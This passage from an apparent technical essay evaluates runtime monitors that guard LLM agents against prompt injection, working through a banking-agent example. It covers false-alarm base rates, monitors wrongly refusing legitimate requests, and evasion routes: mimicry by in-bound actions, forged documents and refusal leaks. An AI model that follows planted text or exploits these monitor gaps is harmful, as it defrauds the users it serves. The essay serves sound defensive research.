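These tests also used an older way of running Progent, with one fixed policy per agent. The team used the policies released with Progent for the AgentDojo agents and wrote their own for the AgentDyn agents. Shi and colleagues report that with the latest version, which writes and updates a policy for each request, the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained useful. Progent therefore stopped about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, more than the 88.4% in the comparison. On Agent Security Bench, whose attacks Dang used against Praetor, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

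Nobody has compared that version with Agent-Sentry on the same runs, and it may do worse on harder tasks. Li and colleagues found that Progent's utility dropped sharply on AgentDyn because it is hard to assign the right permissions when an agent has dozens of tools. Progent allowed 86.7% to 100% of benign traces from the same three settings when it used policies that Sequeira's team wrote by hand. Part of the difference comes from using live runs in one test and replayed traces in the other. The rest suggests that the success of written rules depends heavily on who writes them and how much they know about the tasks to come.

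### What happens with a live agent

The evidence on what an agent does after a refusal comes from the first version of Agent-Sentry, which Sequeira and colleagues ran live on AgentDojo. The number of tasks is calculated from the percentages.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% (75 of 97) | 47.7% | 4.0 seconds |
| Agent-Sentry, first version | 76.3% (74 of 97) | 3.7% | 7.9 seconds |
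| Progent | 73.2% (71 of 97) | 5.4% | 4.3 seconds |
| CaMeL | 37.1% (36 of 97) | 0.0% | 26.6 seconds |

With Agent-Sentry, the agent completed one task fewer than without any defence. The monitor may have refused more than one legitimate call, since an agent can recover from a refusal and still complete its task. The paper doesn't report how often that happened. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, differences of one to four tasks could be due to chance.

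The attack figures show how many attackers reached their goal by the end of the run, including any whose hijacked agent got around a refusal. The figure of over 96% of attacks prevented, given in the paper's introduction, includes the many attacks that the agent's model would have resisted anyway. Without a defence, 47.7% of attacks succeeded. Agent-Sentry stopped about 92% of these and Progent about 89%. Agent-Sentry's rate is close to the block rates that its second version achieved in replay on new test runs, which is some evidence that replay doesn't greatly exaggerate the protection. The two versions differ too much for a closer comparison.

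The judge also slowed the live run. Agent-Sentry nearly doubled the time per run, while Progent's fixed rules added about a quarter of a second. CaMeL took more than six times as long as the unprotected agent because it calls two models repeatedly. The second version with trees should be much faster than the first because it sends few calls to its judge, but that estimate was calculated, not measured on a live agent.

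Two details make the live results harder to interpret. The paper names GPT-4o as the agent's model in one place and GPT-5-mini in another, and the two differ in how readily they follow planted text. The first version's graphs also came from traces that extended AgentDojo, so the monitor had probably learned from runs of the same tasks the team tested it on.

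## What happens to legitimate requests the monitor has not seen?

A bank's customers will ask its agent for things that appear in no earlier trace, such as scheduling rent payments from the terms of a lease. A monitor with tight limits blocks these requests, but loosening the limits also gives attackers more freedom to depart from past behavior. Designers make this tradeoff mainly when they decide how to handle a tool call that has no precedent.

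### Unfamiliar calls

| Monitor | Treatment of a call unlike any in training |
|---|---|
| Praetor | Blocks it |
| Agent-Sentry, first version | Sends it to the judge |
| Agent-Sentry, second version with rules | Allows it if no rule matches |
| Agent-Sentry, second version with trees | Scores it like any other call |

Praetor therefore stops both new attacks and new legitimate requests, while the rule-based classifier lets both through unless they set off a known combination of warnings. With the trees, the outcome depends partly on the two thresholds. If the rent payment from the lease scores 0.70, the monitor blocks it because the upper threshold is 0.66. If the bank raised that threshold to 0.80, the payment would go on to the later checks, and the judge would probably allow it because the customer asked for it. An injected payment with the same features would also score 0.70 and reach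 the judge.

The lower threshold controls how readily the classifier allows a call without further checks. A cautious bank could lower this threshold and raise the upper one so that the classifier decided only the clearest cases, but the judge would then have to review more calls. Sequeira and colleagues chose 0.33 and 0.66 simply to divide the range into thirds.

### Learning from more of the runs

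For the first version, Sequeira and colleagues measured how much the monitor's performance depends on the number of runs it learned from. They built the functionality graphs, the stored lists of patterns, from half, nine tenths and all of their traces, and tested the monitor on the whole collection each time.

| Traces used for learning | Benign traces allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
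| 50% | 79.55% | 7.49% |
| 90% | 92.11% | 8.87% |
| 100% | 94.61% | 9.46% |

The 79.55% in the top row is an average over familiar and new runs, because the test included the traces already learned. The paper gives no separate figure for the new ones, but simple arithmetic gives an estimate. If the familiar half did as well as at full coverage, the utility x on the new half follows from

½ × 94.61% + ½ × x = 79.55%, so x ≈ 64%

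By this estimate, the monitor refused more than a third of the benign runs it had not learned from. The familiar half probably passed more often than at full coverage, because with fewer attacks on record, fewer benign patterns were ambiguous. The true pass rate for the new half may therefore be somewhat lower than estimated. It would be 59% if every familiar run had passed.

These estimates are surprisingly low. The first version sends unseen patterns to its judge, which on its own allowed 91% of benign traces, so unfamiliarity alone should have led to few blocked runs. The likely cause is the attack graph, because the monitor blocks any pattern in it without consulting the judge. When the only benign examples of a pattern were in the half held back, the monitor had often seen that pattern only in attacks, which far outnumber the benign traces. If the judge allowed about 91% of the runs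 that reached it, the attack graph must have blocked roughly three in ten of the new benign runs.

The same mechanism explains why attacks succeed slightly more often as the monitor learns more. For example, if the agent reads a file and then changes a scheduled payment, the monitor blocks the change until the record contains an honest case of that pattern. After that, the pattern is ambiguous, and the judge decides. Most honest requests of this kind then pass, but so do a few attacks that the monitor used to block automatically. Between half and full coverage, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.1% to 13.2% for the banking agent, whose honest and attacked runs overlap heavily, but only from 1.7% to 2.3% for the travel agent.

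On these figures, learning from more traces is well worth the few extra attacks the monitor would miss. If a bank handles 100,000 runs and injections hijack 100 of them, a monitor with full coverage would let through about 15,000 more legitimate runs and two more attacks than one with half coverage. A real bank would gain less, because part of the improvement comes from testing the monitor on runs it has already learned.

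### Requests written by other people

Sequeira and colleagues gave the second version a harder test. They trained it on Agent-Sentry Bench, which consists mostly of requests they had generated themselves, and tested it without further training on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. Training and testing used the same agents, tools and simulated accounts, so the main difference was the new requests.

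| Test | Trees: benign allowed | Trees: attacks blocked | Rules: benign allowed | Rules: attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New runs from the team's own collection | 96.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | 64.4% | 90.9% | 79.1% | 95.0% |

With the trees, the share of benign runs refused rose about tenfold, from 3.6% to 35.6%. With the rules, it roughly doubled. The test had at most 126 benign runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase of 32 percentage points with the trees is too large to attribute to chance.

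Much of the difference probably comes from how much the user leaves to the agent. An argument is anchored if the user states its value and delegated if the agent has to find it. A typical AgentDojo user tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill, which delegates the account, the amount and the reference. Sequeira and colleagues included more requests in which the user gives the account number but asks the agent to look up the amount in the file.

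A classifier trained on many requests that name the account to pay can learn that honest payments go to those accounts and injected payments go to accounts found in files. When a customer instead asks the agent to find the account in a file, the honest payment has the same features as an injected one. The rules probably suffer less, because their prompt-anchor detector confirms a call if the account is in the prompt but doesn't raise a warning if it's missing.

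A larger training set doesn't make up for this mismatch. The trees did slightly better, at 69.1%, when trained on only about 100 benign runs of the benchmarks' own tasks than when trained on the team's 3,299 benign runs, many of which were of a different kind.

Sequeira and colleagues argue that real users would normally state at least one sensitive value, which would make the results on their own collection more realistic. They cite no data on what real users write, and some customers could plausibly type only "pay the attached invoice". A bank could check this for its own agent by reading a few hundred requests.

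Detectors that inspect retrieved text for injections have a similar problem. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested several of them on harmless material. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. On τ-bench, another agent benchmark, it flagged 66.9%. A typical false alarm was on a message confirming a password change. A detector from Horizon-Labs flagged 0.0% and 0.7% on the same two benchmarks, so such alarms are avoidable. But a detector's record on ordinary text did not predict its false alarms on tool results, so an operator has to measure them on the agent's own traffic.

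### How many alarms are real?

A false-alarm rate of 3.6% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Let p be the share of runs that contain a successful injection, d the share of those that the monitor blocks, and f the share of honest runs that it blocks by mistake. Then

share of blocked runs that are real attacks = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a successful injection. With the trees' results on the team's own collection, this gives

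0.001 × 0.968 ÷ (0.001 × 0.968 + 0.999 × 0.036) ≈ 2.6%

In 100,000 runs, the monitor would stop about 97 attacks and 3,600 honest runs, or 37 honest runs for every attack.

| Runs with a successful injection | Blocked runs that are real attacks |
|---|---|
| 39%, as in Agent-Sentry Bench | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.27% |

With the error rates from the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, the figure for one attack in 1,000 would fall from 2.6% to 0.25%.

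The rate of one hijacked run in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate may be much lower for an agent with a strong model. If one run in 20 encountered an injection and the model followed 0.2% of them, as Claude Opus 5 did in Anthropic's tests of single attempts, one run in 10,000 would be hijacked. A better model makes the bank safer, but it also means that a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false.

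For the first version, Sequeira and colleagues repeated the tests with extra copies of benign traces to imitate ordinary use. The error rates per trace hardly changed, but the number of false alarms grew. This is expected because the mix of runs affects how many alarms are false, but not how the monitor treats each run.

Blocking can be worthwhile even when few of the blocked requests are real attacks. If each wrongly refused request costs the bank €5 in staff time and customer patience, false alarms cost it about €185 for every attack stopped. That is worth paying for an agent that can transfer thousands of euros, but not for one that can at worst post an unwanted message. For half of all blocks to be correct when one request in 1,000 is an attack, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

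### Blocking, asking or only logging

A block does less harm if the agent can try something else. The best field data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose "auto mode" uses an LLM to approve or refuse commands. These data come from real use, whereas the false-alarm rates for Agent-Sentry and Praetor come from benchmarks. However, auto mode does not learn its limits from benign runs, and Anthropic tuned it mainly for agents that exceed their instructions without any attacker.

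Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower review of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the review cut this to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Agent-Sentry's judge does not review calls that the classifier blocks outright. If it did, legitimate but unusual requests would be more likely to pass, but the results from auto mode suggest that more attacks would pass too.

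The 0.4% false-alarm rate applies to each call, so if errors were independent, a session with 100 such calls would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep this tolerable, auto mode returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and tells it to look for a safer approach instead of trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system hands over to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

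Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one company using auto mode found a refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions. The article takes this as evidence that the monitor "is doing real work", but the company didn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, mistaken refusals alone would affect about 10% of sessions if each had about 26 calls.

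False alarms may also be far more common when requests are vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 253 actions, in which auto mode blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones and missed 81.0% of the harmful ones. The account is second-hand, and the test deliberately varied how precise the request was and how much damage the action could do, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use.

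The monitor could ask the user about a doubtful call instead of refusing it. This seems fair to honest customers but works only if people read the question. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

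If bank customers were as inattentive when asked, they would approve 84 of the 97 attacks the monitor detected in 100,000 runs. Frequent questions also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled.

A bank's customers may do better. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces such prompts. Customers would also see fewer questions. At the trees' false-alarm rate, a customer who used the agent twice a week would get about four a year, rather than dozens in an afternoon. People also pay more attention to some questions than to others, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. A question such as "Pay €84.20 to the account ending in 9902? This number comes from bills.txt, and you have never paid it before" gives the customer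 something specific to check. Tests would have to show whether customers would check it.

The mildest response to an alarm is to log it and let the call proceed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using its rule-based monitor to select runs for human review, not to block calls. The monitor fired on 29.3% of benign AgentDojo runs. In banking, it fired on 97.4% of attacks but also on 79.2% of benign runs, because it reacts to the type of action and legitimate customers also transfer money. Even if used only for review, the monitor would select about 29,300 of every 100,000 benign runs, which would take nearly 490 hours to check at one minute each.

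Logging also comes too late for a transfer that the bank can't recall. It suits actions that the bank can reverse, such as a change of address. Before turning on blocking, the bank could also log what the monitor would have blocked over a few weeks to measure the false-alarm rate for its own customers.

### Filling the gaps in the record

A bank can also reduce refusals by creating the missing honest runs in advance. For the first version, Sequeira and colleagues built a generator that does this:

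1. A program counts how often each tool has followed each other tool and picks a pair that is rare or missing.
2. An LLM plans a sequence of two to five calls that includes the pair.
3. The LLM writes a request that should lead to this sequence, in one of nine styles, such as terse, confused or angry.
4. The agent carries out the request in a simulated environment. If it uses the wrong tools, an LLM rewrites the request and the agent tries again.

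Generated requests reflect their makers' assumptions about users. The second version learned from 757 generated tasks and 3,734 rewordings, but it still refused many benchmark requests that left more to the agent. Filling every gap would also defeat the purpose of the bound. A generator that looks for missing pairs of actions will eventually produce a legitimate request to forward an email and then delete it, and the monitor will then be less likely to flag that sequence.

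### Learning from new runs

The bound needs updating after launch because customers' habits and the agent's tools change. Dang found this when replacing some of the tools in the tests of Praetor. Sequeira and colleagues propose adding new traces at intervals, but they have not built or tested this. They also expect unfamiliar requests to remain a small share of traffic, but the benchmark results give reason to doubt that the share would be small, at least at first.

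Deciding which runs to add is difficult. If the bank adds only runs that the monitor allowed, it never records wrongly refused requests, and the bound stays too tight for requests like them. If it also adds refused runs, somebody has to check that they were legitimate. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, 37 of every 38 refused runs would be legitimate, so a reviewer could easily fall into the habit of approving them all.

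Allowed runs pose the opposite risk, because some contain attacks that nobody noticed. In the example of 100,000 runs, about 96,300 honest runs and three hijacked ones would pass. Those three would hardly change how the trees weight the features overall, but they matter more where the monitor relies on a single precedent. In the first version, if the judge wrongly allows an unseen pattern and the bank records the run as benign, the pattern enters the benign graph, and the monitor allows later matching calls without another check by the judge. In the second version, the novelty features and several detectors also stop reacting to a pattern once it has occurred in one supposedly benign run.

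The missed attacks are concentrated among the kinds the monitor is worst at recognising, and an attacker who finds one that works will repeat it. Each round of learning from them could then make the next attack look more normal to the monitor.

If customers report most fraud within two months, a bank could have the monitor learn only from runs older than that and leave out every disputed payment. It could also require a new pattern to occur with several unrelated customers before treating it as normal, so that one successful theft wouldn't be enough to change what the monitor allows. Both precautions make the monitor refuse honest new requests for longer, and an unusual but legitimate request may never become common enough to be treated as normal.

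Before each update, the bank could also replay its known attacks and check whether the new bound allows any that the old one stopped. A few such cases are likely, because attacks in the coverage experiment succeeded more often as honest examples accumulated. A sudden increase for one kind of action would justify inspecting the traces behind it. The replay can't reveal a learned attack that is unlike any on record.

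## Which injected actions stay inside the bound, and what else could catch them?

An injected action that resembles ordinary work falls inside the learned bound, and the monitor allows it. Better training data or thresholds would stop some of these attacks, but others would get past any monitor that records the same information about the run.

### Identical records

Let r(x) be everything the monitor records about a call x, and let f be the rule that turns this record into a decision. If a legitimate call b and an injected call m leave the same record, then

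r(b) = r(m), so f(r(b)) = f(r(m))

If a legitimate call and an injected call have the same record, the monitor must allow both or block both. More training data or a larger model changes only f, so neither helps. Deciding at random doesn't help either, because a monitor that allows 70% of the legitimate calls with this record also allows 70% of the injected ones.

The same reasoning limits a monitor's overall scores. For any set of records, compare the share of legitimate calls in the set with the share of injected calls in it, and let d be the largest difference that any set gives. Statisticians call d the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two kinds of call leave the same mix of records and 1 if they have no record in common. If the monitor allows the calls in a set A, then

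legitimate share allowed + injected share blocked = 1 + (legitimate share in A − injected share in A) ≤ 1 + d

Suppose a fifth of a bank's legitimate payments go to accounts that the agent found in a file, and all of a thief's payments produce the same record as these. The other records cover 80% of legitimate payments and none of the thief's, so d is 0.8, and the share of legitimate payments allowed plus the share of thefts stopped can be at most 1.8. The monitor reaches that limit only by refusing every payment to an account found in a file, and if it allows them all, it stops none of the thefts.

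The value of d depends on the attacker as well as the monitor. High benchmark scores show that the benchmark's attacks left unusual records, but an attacker who is free to choose other actions can look for ones that leave ordinary records.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about skills, reusable packages of instructions and code that an agent can install. In its example, two email skills have identical code, but one skill's instructions use a fixed template and the other's tell the model to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who has evidence only about the code must reach the same verdict on both. If the reviewer must never approve a leaking skill, it can approve neither, and the system has to keep checking the emails of both. Just before a call runs, the monitor has the missing evidence, which is the actual arguments and the user's request, and can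 still stop the call.

Researchers who built monitors for ordinary programs had the same problem and called it mimicry. An attacker who has taken over a program can arrange its system calls to match a normal sequence. An attacker who plants text for an agent to read has less control, because the model may ignore the text or follow it imprecisely. But mimicry may take less effort against an agent, since a banking agent's normal work already includes making payments, which is what a thief wants it to do.

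The limit depends on what the monitor records, so a monitor can avoid it by recording something that differs between the two calls. The classifier's 17 features cannot distinguish the genuine bill from the bill with the added line, but the excerpts that Agent-Sentry's judge reads can. Other systems add different evidence.

### When the agent has to act on what it reads

Injected actions can most easily pass as legitimate when the user leaves decisions to the agent. If a user writes "do what Alice asked in her email", the agent must read the email to know what to do, so a monitor can't refuse every action that originates there. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLure, a benchmark of 40 such tasks in banking, travel, office and Slack settings. Each request omits details that the agent must look up.

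Each task comes with eight attacks written to fit the surrounding material, which makes 320 cases. Some attacks supply a false value, and others invent a condition or a criterion for choosing between options. The planted text may be in a tool result, a document, a tool's description, the agent's memory, an installed skill or a message from another agent. Four people who use agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the cases. Two of the researchers then checked them and sent 23 back for redesign.

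The team's defence, also called ARGUS, checks whether legitimate evidence supports each action:

1. Before the run, an LLM derives three conditions from the user's request. They fix the limits of the task but leave open whatever the user left open.
2. When the agent reads something, an LLM divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing the agent has read supports.
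3. When the agent proposes an action, an LLM traces each argument to the passages behind it. It can follow a calculation, such as a balance that the bill describes as the sum of two charges.
4. If an argument rests on an anomalous passage, another check determines whether the benign passages alone would give the same value.
5. ARGUS compares the whole action with the three conditions. If any check fails, it blocks the call and tells the agent what to verify before trying again.

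For the bill with the added line, ARGUS should label the line anomalous, find no benign support for the account ending in 9902, and send the agent back to pay 4417. ARGUS still allows some actions that depend on a document's contents. In one published case, the user asks for an update, and a landlord's notice determines what that update is. The first version of Agent-Sentry would block a similar request.

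With GPT-4o-mini as the model for both the agent and the checks, 92 of the 320 attacks (28.8%) succeeded without a defence and 12 (3.8%) succeeded with ARGUS. When there was no attack, the agent completed 35 of the 40 tasks with ARGUS and 37 without it. MELON, a defence that reruns the agent with part of its input masked, let through only 1.6% of attacks, but the agent completed only 26 of those tasks. ARGUS did not improve task completion under attack. The agent completed the user's task in 34.1% of attacked runs with ARGUS, compared with 38.4% without a defence.

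Most of ARGUS's protection comes from labelling the passages. When Weng and colleagues treated each text as a single benign passage, 25.0% of attacks succeeded. Removing any one of the other checks raised the rate to only 7.5–11.2%. ARGUS therefore depends heavily on an LLM that, like Agent-Sentry's judge, reads the attacker's text.

The team also tested attackers who knew the defence. The four people who had written the attacks received ARGUS's design, its prompts and a record of how it had handled each attack, then rewrote the attacks. The success rate rose to 5.9%, mainly because attacks in messages from other agents succeeded 15.0% of the time, up from 2.5%. Such messages normally contain claims about what the user wants, so a false claim is less conspicuous there. The reported figure covers one final rewrite per case, and an attacker who could keep trying would probably do better.

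One successful attack used a forged invoice that listed only the attacker's account. All the evidence was consistent, so ARGUS allowed the payment, just as Agent-Sentry's judge would allow a false bill that reads like a real one. Weng and colleagues note that auditing the agent's actions cannot establish whether a document is authentic. They suggest signed records, checks on the issuer and comparisons with other records. For instance, a bank could compare the account holder's name with the supplier's.

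### When planted text changes the decision

The line that got the customer's rent payment cancelled supplied no value, so a graph of copied values can't connect it with the cancellation. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of influence by having the agent choose its next step again after reading a toned-down version of the same text. That version is designed to keep the facts and remove only the pressure to act, whereas NeuroTaint's similar test neutralises the text entirely.

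He and colleagues define the quantity they would like to measure as the control effect of the retrieved text on a call c:

control effect = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original text. The other probability, p₀(c), is for an ideal version of the text that informs the agent without steering it. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the control effect is log 90, or about 4.5 with natural logarithms. If it stays at 0.9, the effect is 0. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard estimates the effect from a single rerun:

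1. An LLM rewrites each tool result. It turns data that looks like a tool call into ordinary prose and turns commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
2. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten results. Keeping the earlier actions fixed stops the two runs from drifting apart for harmless reasons.
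3. AttriGuard allows the original call if the rerun produces the same one. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, an LLM decides whether the call still fits the request. If the rerun doesn't use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

In the rent example, the customer wanted only a summary. A report that the file tells AI assistants to cancel a payment gives the agent little reason to cancel one, so the cancellation call should disappear in the rerun. The doctored electricity bill is harder to catch because the rewritten file would still state that the supplier now uses the account ending in 9902, and the agent might pay that account again.

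AttriGuard doesn't claim to cover cases where the user lets untrusted content fully determine the argument the attacker wants to control. The doctored bill seems to be such a case. He et al. removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either for this reason or because the attack only changed the agent's written reply.

With AttriGuard in place, no attack in the remaining 882 cases succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, in any of four fixed wordings. When there was no attack, Gemini's task completion rate rose from 58% to 67% with AttriGuard, while Llama's fell from 60% to 54%. The average run took about three times as long with AttriGuard, going from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini.

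He and colleagues then tested AttriGuard at its strictest setting against an automated attacker with full knowledge of the defence and the user's task. The attacker had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama, and raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no more successes against Gemini. With so few cases, the true success rate against Gemini could plausibly be from 3% to 16%.

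All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. Looking something up online is a reasonable step in many tasks, so the planted text could mention the site as a source of information without telling the agent to do anything. The agent then visited it in the rerun too. AttriGuard doesn't learn from past runs, but like a learned bound, it missed injected actions that could plausibly be part of the user's task.

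### When a refusal gives something away

Blocking a call can also leak information to an attacker. Suppose planted text makes an agent request an employee's salary record, and the monitor blocks the request because the record is protected. The agent gets no salary data but learns that the record exists. If it emails this to an outsider, the provenance graph contains no edge from the record to the email, because the agent copied nothing from the record.

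*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes this leak and proposes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which adds refused calls to the provenance graph. Nobody can observe whether a refusal influenced the model, so ARM draws an edge from the refused call to the next call, whatever it is, and blocks that next call.

ARM also gives each call the lowest trust level of any data in its history. Agent-Sentry's hop depth drops to zero after a trusted retrieval, but in ARM an untrusted email stays untrusted after the agent passes it through a formatting tool. At the default setting, this rule would also block payment of the genuine electricity bill if the bank marked the customer's files as untrusted.

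The evidence for ARM is thin. Chinaei wrote three attack scenarios, each built around a feature the comparison system lacked. ARM blocked all three, while the comparison system missed them all. The checks took less than a millisecond because ARM doesn't use an LLM. The results show that the features work as designed, but Chinaei didn't test ARM on ordinary tasks, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

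That rate could be high. ARM treats the call after a refusal as suspect, but a live agent often recovers from a mistaken refusal by checking something and trying again, as agents did in the tests of Praetor. Chinaei's description doesn't make entirely clear whether the rule covers every call or only those that send something out. If it covers every call, one refusal blocks the next call, and that block counts as a new refusal, which blocks the call after it. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can miss a leak several calls later. A simpler precaution would be to give the agent the same message whether a record is protected or doesn't exist.

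Agent-Sentry never refuses a read, so the salary example couldn't arise in that form. Its refusals could still reveal, for instance, that a customer has never paid a certain account. The tests on recorded runs can't detect such leaks.

### Checking whether the user authorised the call

A customer who has cancelled payments before has not thereby asked the agent to cancel this one. Several systems therefore check whether the current request permits a call, however common the call is. Progent and ToolFence do this with permissions derived from the request. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes SARA, which also records the actions that retrieved text calls for. It keeps three records during a run:

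- The permissions in the user's request. They cover the kinds of action, the recipients or objects, and any values the user gave.
- The actions that retrieved text has called for. An LLM reads each tool result without the user's request and notes any passage that would by itself prompt a particular tool call, along with the arguments.
- The results of calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. These can supply details such as a file's identifier, but they can't add permissions.

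SARA lets the agent's tool calls through without a full review until the agent retrieves text containing an instruction to act. After that, SARA reviews every call that changes anything outside the agent. The call must serve the user's request and follow from earlier permitted steps, and every argument must come from an acceptable source. An account number that first appeared in a retrieved instruction remains unacceptable even if the agent later finds it in the bank's own records, unless the user also supplied it.

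The designs suggest the following results for the cases discussed so far, though nobody has tested these systems on them.

| Case | Agent-Sentry's classifier | ARGUS | AttriGuard | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine bill | Ambiguous | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Bill with an added line naming a new account | Ambiguous | Blocks | May allow | Blocks |
| Forged bill with the account number replaced | Ambiguous | Allows | Allows | Allows |
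| Planted line that cancels the rent | Depends on the order of calls | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

The first row assumes that the bill only states the account number. If the bill reads "Please pay to the account below", SARA's LLM could take this as a call for action, and the number would then be unacceptable even though the customer asked the agent to pay the bill.

The researchers tested SARA with live agents on AgentDojo and an enlarged version of AgentDyn, using 8,730 attack cases for each of two models.

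| Model and benchmark | Attacks that succeed, without → with SARA | Tasks completed when there is no attack, without → with SARA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.8% → 0.06% | 72.5% → 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.1% → 0.17% | 65.0% → 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.3% → 0.62% | 87.7% → 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.9% → 0.63% | 79.0% → 67.1% |

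SARA stopped at least 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agents completed 6 to 12 percentage points fewer tasks. The loss was greater on AgentDyn, where more of the details come from what the agent reads. The loss also depends on how well the model replans after a refusal. Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate on AgentDyn fell from 52% to 38%. SARA roughly doubled the text the models had to process.

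When SARA was tested without its record of the actions called for in retrieved text, about 3% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4o-mini. When it instead ignored the results of earlier permitted calls, almost no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell by 10 to 13 percentage points, because SARA rejected details that the agent had legitimately looked up.

In the same tests, AttriGuard let through 0.5% to 1.2% of attacks, compared with none in its own team's main tests. CaMeL completed 25% of the AgentDyn tasks with one model and 49% with the other, although it had completed none in earlier tests. These differences are a reason to be cautious about any ranking in which one team configures its rivals' systems.

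SARA assumes that the user, the tool descriptions and the program that runs the tools are trustworthy. It doesn't cover a user who tells the agent to carry out whatever a document says. The main tests used four standard injection wordings, none of them written with SARA in mind.

PACE is the system that Li and colleagues built on their argument about skills. Immediately before a call runs, PACE fixes its arguments so that they can't change and makes two checks:

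- A path check looks in the provenance graph for a route from untrusted content or private data to an unsafe effect. If there is one, PACE finds the cheapest way to cut it, which often means blocking the call.
- An effect check compares what the call would do with permissions that a program derives from the user's request alone. Text that the model writes can't widen these permissions.

In tests on eight benchmarks with three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. The agents' scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points. In an experiment with 1,167 paired cases, most of the protection came from the effect check, which supports checking what the user authorised. An adaptive search achieved none of 30 goals outside the user's permissions, though this result is compatible with a true success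 rate of nearly 10%.

The formal guarantees in the paper don't fully apply to these results. They require PACE to keep every cut that the path check makes, but the version in the experiments could restore a blocked call if its effects were authorised. The guarantees also cover only the effects and data flows that the tool descriptions list. PACE recognises private data in several encodings, but it can miss data that has been paraphrased or translated.

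Like ToolFence's permissions, these checks can be no more specific than the user's request, which is why the forged bill in the table above passes.

If such a check came after Agent-Sentry's tree classifier, it would receive only the few actions that the trees leave undecided, so it would miss any in-bound attack that the trees score as benign. To catch these attacks, the check would have to run on every action, which would give up most of the time that the classifier saves. A bank could compromise by running the check on every payment to an account that the customer didn't name, whatever score the classifier gives.

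### Attackers who know the monitor

The three injection wordings in Agent-Sentry's tests predate the monitor, and no attacker in those tests chose an action because the monitor was likely to accept it. The published block rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the monitor. Dang's tests of Praetor are closer to a real contest between attacker and monitor, because a simulated attacker probed the monitor to learn which steps it permitted.

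In the AttriGuard experiments, adaptive attackers raised their success rate against four other defences from under 5% to between 25% and 82%. Agent-Sentry could do better or worse against such attackers, because they should gain little by rephrasing an instruction but might gain a lot by choosing a different action.

A fair test of a learned bound would therefore let the attacker vary the action as well as the text. It would also report results separately for attacker goals that fit the user's task and those that don't, since AttriGuard failed only on goals that fit. Each attempt would need a live run rather than a replayed trace, because the attacker has to see how the agent and the monitor respond before planning the next attempt.
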